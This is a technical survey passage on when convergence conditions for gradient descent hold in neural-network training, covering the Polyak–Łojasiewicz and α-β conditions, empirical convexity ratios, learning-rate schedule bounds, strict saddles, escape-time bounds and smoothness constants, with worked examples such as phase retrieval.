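PL requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above L*, without referring to the position of a minimum. If training follows the gradient continuously, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μ(L − L*). The excess loss L − L* therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2μt). Gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size η multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ημ per step.

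For (ab − 1)², the squared length of the gradient is 4(a² + b²) times the loss. The PL condition therefore holds with μ = 2 outside the unit circle, even though the loss is not convex near any of its minima. The condition fails for every positive μ only in regions that include the saddle at the origin or come arbitrarily close to it.

In a single-index model, the PL constant μ depends on the overlap m. On the sphere, the squared length of the population gradient is φ′(m)²(1 − m²), and dividing it by φ(m) gives the largest possible 2μ at that overlap. This ratio is 16m² for phase retrieval and about 108m⁴ for the cubic activation near the equator. At m = 0.5, the values are 4 and 5.8, which are good constants for the descent phase. At a typical random start, where m² is about 1/N, they are 16/N and 108/N², or about 0.005 and 0.00001 for N = 3000. A theorem that assumes PL with a fixed μ may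 therefore cover the descent phase but not the search phase.

#### Very wide networks

Liu and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy a version of PL near their starting point, with L* = 0. The argument uses the n × N matrix J of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the N parameters. If the loss L is half the summed squared error, its squared gradient norm is rᵀJJᵀr, where r is the vector of prediction errors. This is at least 2μL, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix JJᵀ, called the tangent kernel. In the example (ab − 1)², the kernel is the number a² + b².

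In a wide network, the kernel is positive definite at a random start, and its smallest eigenvalue changes by at most a constant times 1/√width within a ball around the start, so it stays positive throughout the ball if the network is wide enough. Liu and colleagues show that if PL holds in a ball whose radius is of order 1/μ, the ball contains a global minimum, and gradient descent from the centre converges to it exponentially fast.

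The test always fails when there are more samples than parameters, because the kernel's rank is at most the number of parameters and its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models never satisfy their condition. Their conclusion holds when no parameter values fit the labels exactly, since a minimum then has zero gradient and positive loss. But in noiseless phase retrieval with many samples, the signal fits every label and the normalised loss is strongly convex near it, so PL holds there even though the kernel has zero eigenvalues.

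Islamov and colleagues report that the weakest known requirement for a network to be sufficiently wide is a width of order n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that is about 15 million neurons, ignoring constants. With 784 pixels per image, the first layer alone would have over 11 billion weights.

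#### Networks of ordinary width

Islamov and colleagues also tested the conditions on a smaller network, a three-layer LSTM (a recurrent network for text) trained on two standard text datasets. For the first part of training, the gradient step pointed away from the parameters at which training ended, so aiming failed relative to that point. PL could hold along the path only with μ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Even at a step size of 1, this guarantees only that the excess loss falls by a factor of e every 10 to 100 million steps. The network trained much faster than that, so PL does not explain its success.

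In a second test, which involved learning to separate data by a plane, the gradient became almost zero while the loss was still large. No useful μ is compatible with this. Islamov and colleagues therefore propose a condition that allows saddles and spurious minima. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on sample i, ℓᵢ* the lowest value it can reach on its own, and xₚ the global minimum of the full loss nearest to x. Their α-β-condition, with its two constants written as A > B > 0, is

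(x − xₚ)·∇ℓᵢ(x) ≥ A(ℓᵢ(x) − ℓᵢ(xₚ)) − B(ℓᵢ(x) − ℓᵢ*) for every sample i.

Its relation to convexity becomes clear if we set A = B + 1 and average over the samples:

L(x) − L* ≤ (x − xₚ)·∇L(x) + Bσ².

Here σ² is the average of L* − ℓᵢ*, which is zero if one set of parameters minimises the loss on every sample. The result is the convex inequality with an allowance of Bσ². A larger B makes the condition easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee. For smooth losses, Islamov and colleagues prove that SGD approaches L* only up to an error that includes 2Bσ², however long training lasts. With B = 5 and σ² = 0.1, this term is 1.

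They prove the condition for two-layer ReLU networks in any bounded region, without requiring extreme width, but do not determine the best constants. In experiments, they found constants that worked for image networks, an LSTM and language models with 70 and 160 million parameters. They could check only the points along training paths, using the end of each run in place of xₚ. The condition therefore covers realistic networks, but whether its guarantee is useful depends on the size of Bσ² in each problem.

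### Measuring the inequality during training

Instead of asking whether a loss is convex, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured the two sides of the inequality that the convex proof adds up. Their convexity ratio is

[sum over t of (xₜ − x*)·∇L(xₜ)] / [sum over t of (L(xₜ) − L(x*))],

where x* is the end point of an earlier training run. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. If it is some smaller positive number K, the proof still works, but the bound becomes 1/K times as large. Because the bound falls only as 1/√T, compensating for K = 0.1 takes 100 times as many steps. If the ratio is negative, the proof gives no bound at all.

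Tran and colleagues used two optimisers: SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, and AdamW, which also adapts the step size for each parameter. Their measurements from July 2024 cover two image tasks and two language models:

| Task | Convexity ratio | Effect on the convex bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | Consistent with convexity for AdamW, above 0.5 for SGD with momentum | At most twice as large |
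| BERT (language model) | Between 0.1 and 1 | Up to ten times as large |
| GPT-2 (language model) | Negative for both optimisers | None can be derived |
| ImageNet (larger images) | Similar lack of convexity to GPT-2 | None can be derived |

Both image tasks used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, so whether the convex argument applies depends on the data as well as the architecture.

Tran and colleagues also tested convexity over the length of a single step by comparing each point of a run with the one before it, using the loss on the current batch. The test was always correct on problems known to be convex. The averages were consistent with convexity for CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, kept changing sign for BERT, and indicated non-convexity throughout for ImageNet.

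GPT-2's loss thus looks convex from one step to the next but not relative to the end point. A curved valley can produce this combination. For example, at (a, b) = (1.2, 0.85), the loss (ab − 1)² curves upward along the gradient, yet the gradient step leads away from the minimum at (1, 1). The measurements do not establish that a curved valley is the cause in GPT-2, but they do show that local convexity along the path is not enough for the standard proof, which needs the gradients to point away from one fixed x*.

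The ratio depends on the choice of x*. A convex loss satisfies the inequality for every x*, so one negative ratio with a positive denominator disproves convexity. But the proof needs only one suitable minimum, and a different minimum might give a positive ratio.

### Negative curvature at the start of training

The Hessian gives another measure of how far a loss is from convex. Bu and colleagues summarise several studies of its eigenvalues in neural networks. At random initialisation, the Hessian often has many large negative eigenvalues. Early in training, these move quickly towards zero and become much smaller in magnitude than the positive ones. Bu and colleagues call the resulting landscape approximately convex.

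Whether such an approximation is good enough depends on distance as well as curvature. If no eigenvalue is below −ρ, the loss is what Tran and colleagues call ρ-weakly convex: adding (ρ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex. The inequality in the proof then becomes

L(x) − L* ≤ (x − x*)·∇L(x) + (ρ/2)‖x − x*‖².

The last term adds an error to the bound that further training does not remove. If the lowest eigenvalue is −0.01, this error can be as large as 0.5 at a distance of 10 from x*, even when the positive eigenvalues are 10 or more. That is large for language-model training, where losses are typically around 2 to 3. Whether the loss is convex enough therefore depends on how ρ times the squared distance to the minimum compares with the accuracy one needs, not on how the negative eigenvalues compare with the positive ones.

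Plots of the loss along random directions are a weaker test of convexity, because in high dimension the curvature in a random direction is close to the average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. If 90% of the eigenvalues are 1 and 10% are −1, almost every random direction has a curvature of about 0.8, so the surface looks convex even though it curves downward in a very large number of directions. The evidence for negative curvature is strongest in the region where training starts, so a convex guarantee is least reliable there.

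### Why convex theory can still predict loss curves

The best evidence in favour of convex theory comes from learning-rate schedules, which vary the step size during training. A common schedule lowers it along a cosine curve. Another keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. For step sizes η₁, …, η_T, the argument for the average loss gives the bound

L* + [D² + G²(η₁² + … + η_T²)] / [2(η₁ + … + η_T)].

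This concerns the average over the run, whereas practitioners use the final parameters. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *When, Why and How Much?*, derived a bound for the last step. It has one further term:

(G²/2) · sum over k < T of [ηₖ/(ηₖ₊₁ + … + η_T)] · [(ηₖ² + … + η_T²)/(ηₖ + … + η_T)].

For a constant step size, this term is about ½ηG² log T. The second factor in each summand is a weighted average of the step sizes from step k to the end, so lowering them at the end of training reduces the term and removes the logarithm. The formulas that Bu and colleagues derive from this bound give the following values for 10,000 steps, each with its own best peak step size:

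| Schedule | Bound on L − L* at the last step, in units of DG/√T |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.03 |
| Constant, with cooldown over the last 20% | 2.16 |
| Cosine | 2.06 |
| Linear decrease to zero | 2.00 |

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared this kind of bound with the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model and found that the shapes matched closely. Both the bound and the measured loss dropped suddenly when the cooldown began, and the cosine schedule and the constant schedule with cooldown ended at similar values. The bound also predicts that the best peak step size is about twice as large for the cosine schedule as for the constant schedule with cooldown, which agrees with earlier experiments.

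The agreement is useful in practice. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose step sizes for extended training and to transfer them between schedules, which improved models with 124 and 210 million parameters. But the agreement is not a verified guarantee. The bound applies to SGD, and the experiments used AdamW. To compare shapes, they set D and G to 1, so the bound does not predict the absolute level of the loss. The sudden drop is clearly visible in the bound only if the gradients do not shrink to zero, and it does not appear in the standard bound on the best loss so far.

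Bu and colleagues tested whether the bound can predict actual loss values. They replaced D, G and L* with three free constants, fitted these to the first half of a training run, and predicted the second half. The fits accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95). This worked for an image network and a small GPT-2 model, with several schedules and optimisers.

They modeled the loss at the end of a run with a simpler law, a floor plus a constant divided by √T, and scaled the peak step size in proportion to 1/√T. In 240 runs of GPT-2 models, this law extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer and models about 70 times larger. The extrapolation in size is less direct because the floor and the constant both depend on the model, so only the scaled step size carries over from the smaller model to the larger one.

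Some of the high R² values are weak evidence for the law. Bu and colleagues also fitted it to published results for language models of 15 sizes and obtained an R² of at least 0.978 each time. For the largest model, with 12.56 billion parameters, they fitted two constants to only three runs, so an R² of 1.000 is not surprising. The fitted floors also don't fall consistently as models get larger. The model with 2.98 billion parameters has a floor of 2.016, lower than that of every larger model.

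More importantly, a good fit does not require the convex inequality to hold. Tran and colleagues found it violated for GPT-2 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the same two architectures for which Bu and colleagues made accurate predictions. The GPT-2 experiments used different text collections and the training settings differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to infer convexity from the fit. Once D and G are free constants, they no longer represent a distance and a gradient size, and the formula mainly describes how progress and noise depend on the step sizes.

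The double well (x² − 1)² shows why a loss curve cannot establish convexity. From x = 2, gradient descent with sufficiently small steps stays between 1 and 2. Replacing the loss with zero between −1 and 1 makes the function convex but leaves the run and its loss curve unchanged. A convex theory can therefore predict the curve perfectly, but it provides no information about the hump at x = 0 or a run that starts on it.

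The fits also become accurate only after an initial period, about 2,500 steps for the small GPT-2 model. That is 0.5% of a 500,000-step run, so the law covers nearly all of training. But in the single-index simulations from random starts, the search phase took nearly all the data, so a law that becomes accurate only after that phase would miss most of each run. Bu and colleagues state that they do not know how many steps must pass before convex-like behaviour begins.

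## Checking the conditions on saddle points and smoothness

Convexity and most of its relaxations exclude saddles. Other convergence theorems allow any number of saddles, as long as the loss curves clearly downward in at least one direction at each one. They also assume smoothness, meaning the gradient, and often the Hessian, changes only gradually from point to point.

### The strict-saddle condition

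At a strict saddle, the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. At a critical point where the lowest eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian does not determine whether the loss falls nearby. The functions w³ and w⁴ both have a second derivative of zero at w = 0, but only w⁴ has a minimum there.

A bound on the training time needs to know how strongly the loss curves downward, and it has to cover the points around a saddle as well as the saddle itself. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, therefore define a quantitative condition with four positive constants, written here as τ, γ, r and μ. At every point, at least one of these statements must be true:

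- The gradient has length at least τ.
- The Hessian has an eigenvalue of −γ or lower.
- There is a local minimum within distance r, and within distance 2r of that minimum all eigenvalues of the Hessian are at least μ.

For example, the function ½u² + ¼w⁴ − ½w² has a saddle at the origin and minima at w = 1 and w = −1. When w is between −0.5 and 0.5, the second derivative along w, which is 3w² − 1, is at most −0.25. Everywhere else, either the gradient has length at least 0.15 or a minimum lies within distance 0.15. Within twice that distance of a minimum, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are at least 0.47. The condition therefore holds with τ = 0.15, γ = 0.25, r = 0.15 and μ = 0.47.

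The condition does not limit the number of critical points. Ge and colleagues apply it to tensor decomposition, which recovers N perpendicular vectors from an array built out of them. Reordering the vectors or reversing their signs gives another solution, so there are 2^N · N! solutions, with saddles between them. SGD with added noise still comes close to a solution in a number of steps polynomial in N.

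The strict saddle condition also does not guarantee that the minima are good. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues point out in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that the random functions used as spin-glass models of neural networks have only strict saddles. The theorems guarantee convergence to a local minimum of such a function, but that minimum will usually be spurious. Guaranteeing a global minimum also requires a proof that every local minimum is global.

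For several learning problems, researchers have proved both properties. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) lists matrix completion (recovering a low-rank matrix from some of its entries), matrix sensing, dictionary learning and phase retrieval. Sun, Qu and Wright proved the result for phase retrieval, assuming many samples. Lee and colleagues report that when the same three researchers ran plain gradient descent from 100 random starts, it reliably found minima as good as those from a method that uses the Hessian and needs more computation.

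### Avoiding saddles in the long run

Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random starting point has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. The starting point can be drawn from any distribution with a density. The gradient must be Lipschitz with some constant S, meaning that the gradients at two points a distance d apart differ by at most Sd. The step size η must be below 1/S.

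The proof treats one step of gradient descent as a map from the old parameters to the new ones. Near a strict saddle, this map stretches displacements along the downward direction. By the stable manifold theorem, the points that stay near the saddle forever lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which has zero volume. Any run that converges to the saddle eventually enters this surface. Because η is below 1/S, the map has a smooth inverse, so the set of starting points for all such runs also has zero volume.

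This argument applies to one saddle at a time. It extends to countably many saddles, because a countable union of zero-volume sets has zero volume, but it does not extend directly to a continuous family of saddles, such as the equator in phase retrieval. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to continuous families and to functions whose gradient is not Lipschitz everywhere, such as polynomials of degree four.

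Saddle avoidance took longer to prove for step sizes that shrink towards zero, which are often used in training. Muşat and Boumal (2026) report in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* that an earlier proof for shrinking steps covers only isolated saddles, although early versions of the paper with that proof contained a broader claim. They prove the general case, including gradient descent on curved surfaces such as a sphere.

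None of these theorems bounds the number of steps. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) warns that almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence.

### How the constants enter the running time

Jin and colleagues obtain a time bound by occasionally adding a random perturbation to gradient descent. Whenever the gradient is small and there has been no recent perturbation, the algorithm moves to a random point in a small ball around its current point and then resumes gradient descent. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, the algorithm stops and returns the point from before the perturbation.

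The bound uses a second smoothness constant R, the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. Suppose the gradient has length at most ε but the Hessian has an eigenvalue below −√(Rε). Up to logarithmic factors, escaping then takes about S/√(Rε) steps and lowers the loss by about √(ε³/R). Dividing the second number by the first gives an average reduction of ε²/S per step. An ordinary gradient step with η ≈ 1/S and a gradient of length ε achieves about the same. The total number of steps is therefore of order

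S(L(x₀) − L*)/ε²,

times the fourth power of a logarithm that contains N. Here x₀ is the starting point.

A perturbation works because descent would remain stuck only from a very thin region. The region's thickness along the most downward direction is a small fraction of the ball's radius divided by √N. The region can be curved, and much of the proof consists of bounding its volume without knowing its exact shape.

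To apply the bound to a loss with strict saddles, we set ε to the smaller of τ and γ²/R. A point with a gradient shorter than ε and no eigenvalue below −√(Rε) must then be close to a minimum. This determines how each constant affects the bound:

| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| S or the initial excess loss doubles | Doubles |
| τ halves | Four times as large, if τ is below γ²/R |
| γ halves | 16 times as large, if γ²/R is below τ |
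| R doubles | Four times as large, if γ²/R is below τ |
| N grows from a thousand to a million | At most 16 times as large |
| μ halves | Only the final approach to the minimum takes twice as long |

The downward curvature γ usually deserves the most attention, because it enters the bound to the fourth power. In the example ½u² + ¼w⁴ − ½w², S is about 3.3 and R is 7.2 for w between −1.2 and 1.2, so γ²/R is about 0.0087, well below τ. For a start near the saddle, the bound is about 11,000 steps, even without its constants and logarithms. Gradient descent with η = 0.3 needs about 30 steps to get from w = 0.001 to the neighbourhood of a minimum, so the bound is useful for showing how the time scales but not for predicting it.

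Jin and colleagues also work out the constants for factorising a matrix M of rank k, with the loss ½‖UUᵀ − M‖². If s is the smallest non-zero singular value of M, then τ = s^1.5/24, γ = s/3 and r = √s/3. Starting from U = 0, the bound on the number of steps to reach the neighbourhood of a minimum is of order kκ⁴, where κ is the ratio of the largest singular value to s. For k = 5 and κ = 10, kκ⁴ is 50,000. Jin and colleagues suspect a more specialised analysis would reduce the dependence on κ.

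The bound is weaker with stochastic gradients. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) proves a bound of order 1/ε⁴ for perturbed SGD, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16 instead of 4.

### Exponential time without perturbations

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) show in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that plain gradient descent has no similar time bound in general. They construct a function of N variables on which gradient descent passes N strict saddles, one after another, before it reaches a minimum.

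Near the first saddle, the function is −x₁² + 2.72x₂², plus similar positive terms for the other variables. As gradient descent increases x₁, it shrinks x₂ towards zero. It then reaches a second saddle, which it can leave only by increasing x₂. This takes longer because x₂ is now tiny, and x₃ shrinks even further in the meantime. Escaping each saddle takes at least 3.72 times as long as escaping the one before. Gradient descent has still not reached a minimum after 136,000 steps for N = 10, or after 7 × 10¹⁰ steps for N = 20.

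This happens with probability one when the starting point is drawn uniformly from a cube. The function's smoothness constants grow at most polynomially in N. A perturbation restores the shrunken variable to a fixed small size, so perturbed gradient descent spends about the same time at each saddle and finishes in polynomial time. Du and colleagues observed both patterns in simulations with N = 5 and N = 10.

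The construction is a worst case. It depends on a chain of saddles in a particular order, and its minima lie outside the cube of starting points. Du and colleagues do not rule out that gradient descent is fast on problems with more structure. But *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives an example with only two variables, so exponential time does not require a long chain of saddles.

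SGD's own noise may not replace a deliberate perturbation, because the theorem of Ge and colleagues needs noise in every direction. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* why this condition fails for large models. The noise is a combination of differences between the gradients on individual samples, so n samples produce noise in at most n − 1 directions. The image collection ImageNet has about a million training images, while standard vision transformers have more than ten million parameters. The noise also vanishes wherever the model fits every sample. Qiu and colleagues prove that SGD still avoids strict saddles with probability one, including when it passes through the data in a new random order each time. Like the result for plain gradient descent, this one doesn't limit how long that takes.

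### Separated critical points

The theorems so far concern a single function, but a learner who knows something about the population loss also needs to know whether the empirical loss has the same critical points.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, prove that it does if the population loss is strongly Morse, meaning that wherever the gradient is shorter than some τ, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is either at least γ or at most −γ. The strict-saddle condition requires one clearly negative eigenvalue at a saddle, whereas this one rules out all eigenvalues near zero. The critical points are therefore separated, and a bounded region contains only finitely many.

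The conditions exclude zero eigenvalues because sampling error can change the number of critical points where they occur. Adding a small linear term sw to w² moves the minimum from 0 to −s/2, but it remains a minimum. Adding the same term to w³ removes the critical point if s is positive and splits it in two if s is negative. With s = −0.03, the new critical points are a maximum at w = −0.1 and a minimum at w = 0.1.

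Mei and colleagues show that once n exceeds a constant times N log N, the gradients and Hessians of the empirical and population losses differ by at most about √(N log n / n) throughout a ball. If τ and γ are small, n must be larger by a factor of order 1/τ² or 1/γ², whichever is greater. Each critical point of the population loss then has exactly one counterpart in the empirical loss, with the same index, at a distance of order √(N log n / n)/γ. So if the population loss has few critical points, the empirical loss cannot have exponentially many at these sample sizes.

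One application is a single sigmoid neuron with squared error, the model for which Auer and colleagues constructed exponentially many minima. Mei and colleagues assume instead that each label is 0 or 1, and that the neuron with the true weights gives the probability of a 1. With n of order N log N, the empirical loss then has a single minimum in a ball around the origin, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. They prove a similar result for regression with Tukey-type losses. For a mixture of two equally likely Gaussian clusters, the loss has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the clusters.

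The theorem also assumes that the gradient on one sample has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Phase retrieval violates this assumption because its gradient contains products of four Gaussian variables.

### The Hessian at the equator

For the two single-index examples, we can calculate the Hessian of the population loss φ(m) at every point of the sphere. It has one eigenvalue for the direction towards the signal and another that is shared by the remaining N − 2 directions:

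- towards the signal: (1 − m²)φ″(m) − mφ′(m)
- in every other direction: −mφ′(m)

On the equator, where m = 0, the first eigenvalue is φ″(0) and the second is zero, so the Hessian is φ″(0) times the projector onto the signal.

#### Phase retrieval

For phase retrieval, φ″(0) = −8, so every point of the equator is a strict saddle. The quantitative condition also holds. Let the angle be measured from whichever of v and −v is closer to x:

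| Angle | Which statement is true |
|---|---|
| 60° to 90° | The Hessian has an eigenvalue of −4 or lower |
| 15° to 60° | The gradient has length at least 2 |
| Below 15° | All eigenvalues are at least 4 within 30° of the minimum |

Neither these constants nor the smoothness constants of φ as a function on the sphere depend on N. For the population loss, the bound for perturbed gradient descent therefore depends on the dimension only through a logarithm.

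However, separation fails because the whole equator consists of critical points, and the Hessian has N − 2 zero eigenvalues at each of them. Separation also fails when the length of x can vary. In that case, Li, Tang and Wakin (2019), in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*, find a sphere of saddles perpendicular to the signal, at a distance of |v|/√3 from the origin. If the loss is half the squared error and |v| = 1, the Hessian at these saddles has an eigenvalue of 4 in the outward direction, −4 towards the signal, and zero in all the others.

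Li, Tang and Wakin replace separation with a weaker condition that phase retrieval does satisfy. At points with a small gradient, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian must be clearly positive or clearly negative, but the others may be zero. If the gradients and Hessians of the empirical and population losses are close enough, their minima again correspond one to one, and any critical point of the empirical loss near a population saddle is a strict saddle. The theorem does not determine how many such saddles there are. This is consistent with the counts by Maillard and colleagues, in which saddles remain on the equator at every α while the minima disappear.

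With less data, the empirical loss can fail the strict-saddle condition even though the population loss satisfies it. Below α ≈ 7.5, the Hessian spectrum touches zero at the typical spurious minima in those counts, so no positive μ satisfies the third statement.

#### The cubic activation

For f(z) = z³ − 3z, φ″(0) = 0 and the entire Hessian vanishes on the equator. The saddles there are neither separated nor strict. At small positive overlaps m, the lowest eigenvalue is about −72m. It approaches zero at the equator, so no positive γ works for the whole sphere.

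Here both the theorem's assumption and its conclusion are false. When the overlap m is negative, gradient descent on the population loss raises it by about 36ηm² per step. If η is small enough, this increase is always less than the distance from m to zero, so m approaches zero without crossing it. Half of all random starts have a negative overlap, so gradient descent converges to a non-strict saddle with probability one half. Online SGD is noisy and can cross the equator, m = 0, but how long it stays near this flat region depends on N.

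### Products of weights

Multiplying weights can also produce flat saddles. The loss (ab − 1)² has a strict saddle at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. With a third weight, the loss (abc − 1)² is approximately 1 − 2abc near the origin, which has no quadratic term, so the Hessian there is zero. Starting with every weight at 0.01, gradient descent with η = 0.1 takes about 500 steps to bring the three weights to 0.5, compared with a little over 20 steps for two weights.

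The three-weight loss also has saddles wherever exactly two weights are zero. If the remaining weight is c, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −2|c|. These saddles are strict, but the curvature tends to zero as c does, so again no positive γ works for all of them.

The origin here attracts almost no runs, unlike the equator of the cubic activation. If training follows the gradient continuously, the differences a² − b² and b² − c² stay constant, so only runs that start with |a| = |b| = |c| can end at the origin. When strictness fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, but convergence may still follow from another argument.

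Separation fails for both losses because their global minima are not isolated. At (1, 1), for example, the Hessian of (ab − 1)² has eigenvalues 4 and 0, so the requirement that μ be positive fails too. Matrix factorisation has the same problem, which Jin and colleagues handle by measuring progress towards the nearest minimum instead of requiring strong convexity.

Deep linear networks generalise these products from numbers to matrices. Jin and colleagues credit Kawaguchi (2016) with proving that every local minimum is global for certain classes of deep networks, and linear networks are the standard example. But in a linear network with three or more layers, setting all weights to zero gives a critical point with a zero Hessian, as in (abc − 1)².

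*Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) uses a result that limits where non-strict saddles can occur. Let W be the product of all the weight matrices at a critical point, and let k be its rank. If another matrix of rank k has a lower loss than W, the critical point is a strict saddle. Almost every convergent run therefore ends at a product with the lowest possible loss for its rank. The zero matrix meets this condition because it is the only matrix of rank zero.

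This excludes nearly all the critical functions in the earlier example of a target with 20 independent components, where a linear network can fit any of the 2²⁰ subsets of those components at a critical point. The best product of rank k fits the k strongest components, so only 21 of the 1,048,576 functions have this form, including the global minimum. The others occur only at strict saddles.

### Two ReLU neurons

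For ReLU networks, the answer depends on the target even with only two neurons. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) classifies the critical points of a network that learns the sum of two ReLU neurons. The target's weight vectors have length 1 and form an angle of at most 90°, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the population loss. Every critical point where both trained weight vectors are non-zero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. This settles, for these angles, a 2017 conjecture that there are no spurious minima.

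Some saddles form continuous families, so the saddles are not separated from one another. In one family, both neurons point along the bisector of the two target vectors, so the network acts as a single neuron. When the target vectors are at right angles, the neurons' lengths must add up to 1.51, but any division of that total between them gives a critical point. When the lengths are equal, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is about −0.60. In three or more dimensions, there are also saddles at which the neurons leave the plane of the target vectors on opposite sides. In four or more dimensions, these saddles also form a continuous family.

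The loss is not smooth where a weight vector is zero, so the standard theorems do not apply directly. The October paper proves that almost every run of continuous gradient descent keeps both vectors away from zero and converges to the target. This result does not extend to all larger networks, since Safran and Shamir found spurious minima with six neurons.

A linear target a·v is harder for two ReLU neurons, although they can represent it exactly as ReLU(a·v) − ReLU(−a·v). Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, show that the population loss has continuous families of non-strict saddles. In one family, both neurons point along v. One contributes (c + 1)ReLU(a·v) and the other subtracts c·ReLU(a·v), for some c > 0, so the network outputs ReLU(a·v), which is correct when a·v is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is half that of a network whose output is always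 zero, and it doesn't change with c. The Hessian at these points has zero eigenvalues but no negative ones.

Gradient descent sometimes ends at such points. In the experiments of Tinaz and colleagues, runs with two neurons got stuck when both outgoing weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. Their convergence theorem therefore assumes opposite signs and small initial weights. Under these assumptions, and with n at least a constant times N, gradient descent on the empirical loss converges to the target with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in N. The proof follows the neurons through three stages, as they align with the target, grow and converge, and does not rely on any general property of the saddles.

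### Smoothness constants that grow with the dimension

The step-size limit 1/S and the bound for perturbed gradient descent are useful in high dimension only if S does not grow too quickly with N. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that S grows linearly with N even in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The loss on one sample, (a·x − y)², has Hessian 2aaᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue is 2|a|², or about 2N.

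The two running examples are worse, because their curvature also depends on the projection a·x. This projection can be as large as |a|, or about √N, when x points along the input. The largest curvature on one sample within the unit ball is, to leading order:

| Problem | Largest curvature | Value for N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2N | 2000 |
| Phase retrieval | 12N² | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
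| Cubic activation | 30N³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Averaging over samples solves the problem for linear regression but not for phase retrieval. In linear regression, the largest eigenvalue of the empirical loss's Hessian is about 2(1 + 1/√α)², or 3.5 at α = 10. In phase retrieval, if x points along one of the training inputs, that sample alone contributes about 12N/α to the curvature, or 1200 for N = 1000 and α = 10, while the curvature of the population loss in the unit ball is at most 32.

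Dividing the loss by N would make the constant for linear regression independent of N, but it would not improve a guarantee for gradient descent. If we also multiply the step size by N, gradient descent takes exactly the same steps. The bound of Jin and colleagues doesn't change either, because S, the excess loss and ε all shrink by the same factor.

Some theorems study a version of SGD with added noise. The distribution of its parameters eventually converges to a density proportional to exp(−βL), where a larger β means less noise. According to Ben Arous and colleagues, the time bounds in these theorems can grow exponentially with the smoothness constant of βL, and rescaling the loss to keep that constant bounded makes the final distribution uninformative.

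Linear regression on the sphere shows why. Without label noise, its population loss is 2(1 − m), where m is the overlap with the signal, but almost all of the sphere's volume lies near the equator, where m is close to 0. With β = N, the loss is weighted heavily enough to offset this concentration, and the density of the overlap peaks at about 0.78. The smoothness constant of βL is then proportional to N, so a bound that is exponential in it is useless. With β = 1, the constant is bounded, but the density peaks at an overlap of about 2/N. For N = 1000 this is 0.002, much less than the typical overlap of a random start, 0.03. The dynamics converge quickly to a distribution that contains almost no information about the signal.

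Ben Arous and colleagues replace uniform smoothness with two other assumptions. The first is that φ(m) decreases strictly for all overlaps m between 0 and 1. The second is that, at any given point x, the gradient's sampling error has bounded variance along the signal and a length typically of order √N. An input that points along x can still produce a far larger gradient, as long as such inputs are rare enough.

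Both running examples satisfy these assumptions, including the cubic activation, which has neither strict nor separated saddles. The assumptions place no condition on the Hessian. But the first assumption concerns the unknown data distribution, so a learner cannot verify it from the data alone.

| Assumption | Problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict saddles | Phase retrieval, population loss | Holds, with constants independent of N |
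| Strict saddles | Cubic activation, population loss | Fails on the whole equator |
| Strict saddles | (ab − 1)² | Holds at the saddle, but the minima are not strongly convex |
| Strict saddles | (abc − 1)² and linear networks with three or more layers | Fails when all weights are zero |
| Strict saddles | Two ReLU neurons, two-neuron target | Holds if both weight vectors are non-zero |
| Strict saddles | Two ReLU neurons, linear target | Fails along continuous families |
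| Separated critical points | One sigmoid neuron, labels from the model | Holds |
| Separated critical points | Phase retrieval and cubic activation | Fails on the whole equator |
| Separated critical points | (ab − 1)², (abc − 1)² and both ReLU problems | Fails |
| Smoothness independent of N | Linear regression | Fails on one sample, holds for the average at fixed α |
| Smoothness independent of N | Phase retrieval | Fails on one sample and for the average at fixed α |

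## Estimating how long training takes to leave the starting region

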